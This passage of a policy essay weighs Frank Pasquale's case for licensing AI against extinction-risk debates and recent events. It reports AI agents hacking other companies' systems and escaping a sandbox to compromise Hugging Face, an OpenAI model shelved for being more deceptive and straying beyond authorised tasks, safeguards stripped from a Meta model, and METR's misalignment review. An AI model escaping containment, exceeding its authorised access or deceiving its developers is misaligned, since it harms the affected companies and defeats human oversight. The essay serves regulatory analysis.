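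In early December, the companies accepted their first deadlines. They promised to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

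Parts of this resemble what Pasquale feared. On the day of the signing, Trump told government agencies to call the technology "super intelligence", a grand name for a product. The companies hire their own auditors and have made commitments about the safety of advanced models, but not about the use of personal data or the fairness of hiring software.

Even so, the accord is poor evidence of displacement. If fear of extinction had drawn Washington's attention away from present harms, the government would probably have set strict rules for advanced models and neglected everything else. It chose voluntary promises even for advanced models. It was also responding to real incidents, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The hacked companies suffered a present harm, and AI safety advocates could reasonably see the same incidents as early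 signs of a loss of control.

### Lobbying, China and belief in AI's power

Industry influence is a simpler explanation for weak rules on both present harms and catastrophic risk. A company that dislikes regulation has reason to resist it whether it addresses bias or catastrophe. Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill partly because it might burden California's AI companies. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, The Straits Times reported. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. These donations do not prove that anyone bought a policy, but they show that the industry has ways to influence government that do not depend on fear of AI.

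Competition with China probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. Newsom worried about innovation in a competitive global market, and O'Sullivan writes that governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their "domestic champions". But the EU did not mention China in its official reasons for its delay.

These explanations can also reinforce one another. O'Sullivan argues that rivalry with China seems urgent because people believe whoever builds human-level AI first will dominate the world permanently. On this view, inflated claims about AI do weaken regulation, by making restraint look unpatriotic. Pasquale made a similar point about armies that feel pressure to invest because vendors promise to upset the balance of power. Promises of victory could have this effect even if nobody warned of extinction.

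Weak rules on both present harms and catastrophe are therefore evidence against displacement, but not against Pasquale's claim that officials defer to AI companies. An official who defers to these companies would probably treat them gently on both privacy and catastrophe, and an official who gives in to lobbyists might do the same. Telling deference from giving in to lobbyists requires evidence of officials' reasons, from memos, testimony or interviews. For example, a legislator might drop a bill because a company threatens to move its data centres elsewhere, which is giving in to pressure, or because she thinks only the company understands the technology, which is the deference Pasquale described.

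## Where Pasquale and AI safety advocates agree and differ

In August 2023, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had advised on the pause letter, wrote to NAIAC, the committee on which Pasquale sat. His *NAIAC written statement* (2023) started with bias and discrimination, which he considered the better-established risks. He expected that within one to three years people would misuse AI in ways that threatened democracy and national security. He thought loss of control, which could lead to extinction, might come in as little as five years, but stressed that this was very uncertain. He wanted governments to adopt flexible national rules, negotiate an international agreement beginning with US-China talks, and fund safety research, including classified work on defences against rogue AIs.

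Some legal scholars who share Bengio's concern also share Pasquale's view of corporate incentives. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt argued that policymakers have to deal with both biased lending and catastrophes that are hard to predict. He thinks companies neglect catastrophes because they are racing their competitors and most of the harm would fall on others. One of his comparisons is the 2008 financial crisis, which also shaped *The Black Box Society*. Yonathan Arbel and two other American law professors, Tokson and Lin, go further in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from the research stage onwards, instead of regulating only its uses. They discuss discrimination, fraud and privacy alongside extinction, and they list Pasquale's work on licensing among the best writing on regulating before harm occurs.

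Pasquale and these writers all want binding duties for AI companies. They disagree about how powerful AI is, how to interpret the companies' own warnings, and how early in a system's development the law should apply.

### Deflating AI after three years of progress

In 2023, Pasquale advised deflating AI's reputation by collecting its failures. Besides the beaten Go program and the crashing cars, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) cited a study in which ChatGPT had become significantly worse at identifying prime numbers. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

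AI can also work for much longer without help. The evaluation group METR tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. In March 2025 it was about an hour, meaning that a model succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

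This defeats the part of Pasquale's case that treated AI's embarrassing failures as a sign of its limits. He also wrote in the Commonweal essay that no path leads from mastery of Go to a supreme military strategy. That was a fair point about a program that could only play Go, but it is less reassuring when models can write software, prove theorems and plan their own work. His remark that chatbots would need intense scrutiny from experts in high-stakes areas has held up better. A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, which is too unreliable for unsupervised work in a hospital.

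Pasquale's arguments about liability never depended on AI being weak. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI (2026). Hugging Face's complaint against OpenAI would be the same however capable the agents were, and Pasquale's law on human controllers would give the company someone to hold responsible. He and Malgieri had already written that AI which automates constant attempts to break into websites should be "suspect and restricted". But the incident also exposes a weakness in the strategy of deflating claims about AI's capabilities. The agents did damage because they were good at hacking, so the failure to control them was also evidence of their capability.

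Pasquale's worry about concentrated power becomes more serious as AI improves. A law firm can more easily refuse a chatbot that invents cases than one that does a week's research overnight. If a few companies own the best systems, customers will depend more on those companies.

By October 2024, Pasquale had become readier to say that AI works. In an episode of Cornell Keynotes' *AI Today* that month, he still called a large language model "a language engine, not necessarily a knowledge engine", and he preferred the word "fabrications" to "hallucinations" because there is "not really a mind in there". But he saw "incredible promise" in drug discovery and called spotting melanomas the quintessential use of AI in medicine. He regretted that he had not yet found a dermatologist who used it on him. He also said that doctors may one day get into legal trouble for failing to use a reliable system.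 A year earlier, he and Malgieri had mentioned melanoma detection mainly to warn that the data did not represent patients of all racial backgrounds. He does not appear to have said publicly how the advances of 2025 and 2026 affect his view, or whether he now takes extinction more seriously.

### Warnings that cost money

Company leaders gave up very little by warning of extinction in 2023. On 12 September 2026, the heads of three of the largest AI firms seemed to agree that they should moderate the pace of development. In *Holding up more voices in this big week*, the legal scholar John Palfrey (2026) welcomed the apparent agreement but pointed out that these were "just words from corporate actors" who had mostly charged ahead.

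Two companies have since delayed or shelved models over safety concerns. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short in tests of alignment, or how well a system's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

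This is hard to explain as advertising, because a company that only wanted to seem powerful could have issued the warning and released the model anyway. But the sacrifices are modest. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

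Caution can also benefit AI companies. Customers who give an AI agent access to their email and bank accounts do not want it to deceive them or exceed its instructions, so OpenAI might have held back the same model even if nobody there feared extinction. If companies have a reputation for restraint, governments may also settle for voluntary promises, such as those in the White House Accord.

Pasquale expected companies to keep winning some lenient treatment. In the 2024 discussion, he predicted that many courts would excuse the use of copyrighted works for training because "we really want to see this technology go forward", though he thought they would be stricter about what the systems produce. He expected the courts to defer out of enthusiasm for AI rather than fear of it.

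Other critics put more weight on fear. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story imposed by the industry. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that independent academics tell it too. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in 1953 and chose to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks.

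But Swoboda and colleagues noted that a company that frightens politicians may end up more heavily regulated. Some politicians do want to stop the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of corporate power, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to create a federal agency that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. In *Demystifying the AI Discourse*, Hu and Sobel (2026) find much of the current debate disorienting and count Sanders and Amodei among the "authority figures of all stripes" who have taken part in it.

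Current and former Anthropic staff also gave warnings in September. TheWrap's coverage of a warning by Jacob Coxon quoted a description of people at Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. If that is accurate, sincere fear and commercial ambition lead to the same conduct. The more dangerous the technology seems, the more important winning becomes to a company that considers itself careful. Pasquale's law against arms races addresses this reasoning, since a rule that binds every competitor would let a careful company slow down without falling behind.

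Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that the public pays for AI and sustains it, so it should ask companies that issue extinction warnings for more than a promised boost to the economy. Their argument applies whether or not the warnings are sincere. A company that says its product threatens human survival has little basis for objecting when a government asks it to prove that the product is safe.

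### Permission before release

Pasquale had been working on such a rule since before ChatGPT. In May 2022, a year before the extinction statement, he and Gianclaudio Malgieri, a specialist in data protection law at Leiden University, proposed a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk AI in *From Transparency to Justification*.

The finished 2023 article describes a licensing system in which a product is presumed unlawful until the company that wants to develop, sell or use it satisfies a public authority that its AI is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The public would see the company's justification, or a summary of it, and people affected by the system could use it to challenge decisions. The authority could then audit the company and require it to renew its licence, as ageing drivers do to show that they can still see and hear well enough. Licence fees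 would help pay for the authority's work.

Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish explaining how a system reached a result from justifying the system, which requires showing that both the result and the method were acceptable. They illustrate this with research on people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. These people's mouse movements tended to contain tiny tremors that only machine learning could detect. A healthcare provider could obtain a licence to use the tremors for early diagnosis, but an employer could not obtain one to reject job applicants, however well it explained its software.

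Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. But a start-up that scores students can also do serious harm, so they would adjust the duties of small firms rather than exempt them. They also see a practical problem with acting late. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and many users who had come to depend on it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the authority was right to act, but they argued that a check before release would have spared it from having to choose between allowing a harmful product and distressing its users.

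They mention that some leading AI developers were also calling for licensing. This might have made Pasquale suspicious, since a large company can afford tests and lawyers that would bankrupt a smaller rival. He supported licensing anyway, so he evidently did not think a proposal was wrong just because it suited the industry.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing AI engineers instead of AI systems, so that the engineers could resist employers who put profit ahead of safety. This is close to Pasquale's faith in the professions. But Sharma would have the engineers police themselves, which would not let the public decide whether a particular system should be released.

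### Damages that no one could collect

Prior approval also helps with a problem that liability cannot solve. Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a court cannot take more than the company has, so the company's expected liability is at most $1 billion. If a $10 billion safeguard would remove the risk, society should want the company to buy it, but the threat of a lawsuit is not enough to make the company do so.

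The threat of damages can't deter anyone from causing extinction, however high the law sets them, because there would be no victims to sue and no court to hear them. Executives would still have reason to fear for their own lives, but one who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a rival will take it anyway, may go ahead.

Pasquale said in 2024 that making AI companies give up unjust gains would serve a purpose even if the money were burned. That is a good reply to a company that says it cannot work out how much it owes each artist, but it does not help with extinction, because no one would be left to collect the money.

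Malgieri and Pasquale recognise that some wrongs are "too serious to be recompensed ex post", meaning after the event. They mean violations of fundamental rights, but their reasoning applies even more strongly to extinction. A licensing authority can act before the harm, by refusing permission or punishing a company that proceeds without it, while courts still exist to enforce the decision. Pasquale applied the same reasoning to mental health chatbots in 2024. He described a chatbot that congratulated a researcher on taking care of her health after she typed that she might as well throw herself off a canyon. If she had meant it, her family could have sued for malpractice, but he thought regulation was needed in areas "where we don't want to have a really bad outcome".

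### What a licence might miss

Malgieri and Pasquale would generally require a company to obtain a licence before putting its system on the market. A system that can escape human control might do so earlier, during training or internal use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a sandbox, and a rule about commercial release might not have covered them. In one passage, Malgieri and Pasquale call for scrutiny before companies collect the data, but do not explain how a licence would work at that stage. Arbel and colleagues' proposal is better suited to this danger because it covers research and development.

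Malgieri and Pasquale follow the draft EU law in defining high risk by field of use, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose model has no single field. They sometimes suggest extending the requirement to all AI systems, which would cover such a model, but they take most of their tests from data protection law. An authority could interpret "correctable" to mean that the company must be able to stop the system, but it would need further tests to find out whether the system might deceive the people examining it.

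Some releases are also irreversible. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Once people have downloaded such a model, an authority cannot recall the copies by revoking the licence. This strengthens the case for checking models before release, but it also means that one country's licence offers limited protection. Bengio wanted international monitoring because computer and biological viruses cross borders.

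An authority would also need evidence it could trust. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting on goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

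Someone who doubts that extinction is near can cite METR, which agreed that the current risk was low. AI safety advocates can reply that reassurance based on limited capabilities will not last long if those capabilities keep doubling every few months. Pasquale could point to the examples Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic knew more about its own safety than its customers did, and *The Black Box Society* describes this kind of imbalance as a one-way mirror.

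Without a licensing law, Anthropic can keep selling its models despite the gaps in its evidence. Malgieri and Pasquale's presumption would put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would have to fill those gaps first and might not be able to. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Until such tools exist, an authority that insisted on strong proof would refuse every frontier model a licence, in effect pausing releases. If it accepted weak proof, its licences would be little evidence of safety and might give the public false confidence.

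An authority with a limited staff would also have to decide what to examine first. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but object that superintelligence gets outsized attention when existing models already need urgent regulation. Kolt would give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing the costs and benefits of regulation. Pasquale has always distrusted long-range estimates, but Kolt does not rely on precise ones, and Arbel and colleagues favour precaution because nobody can yet be certain of the costs or benefits. They could all support licensing both a hiring system and a frontier model but disagree about which should get the authority's best engineers.
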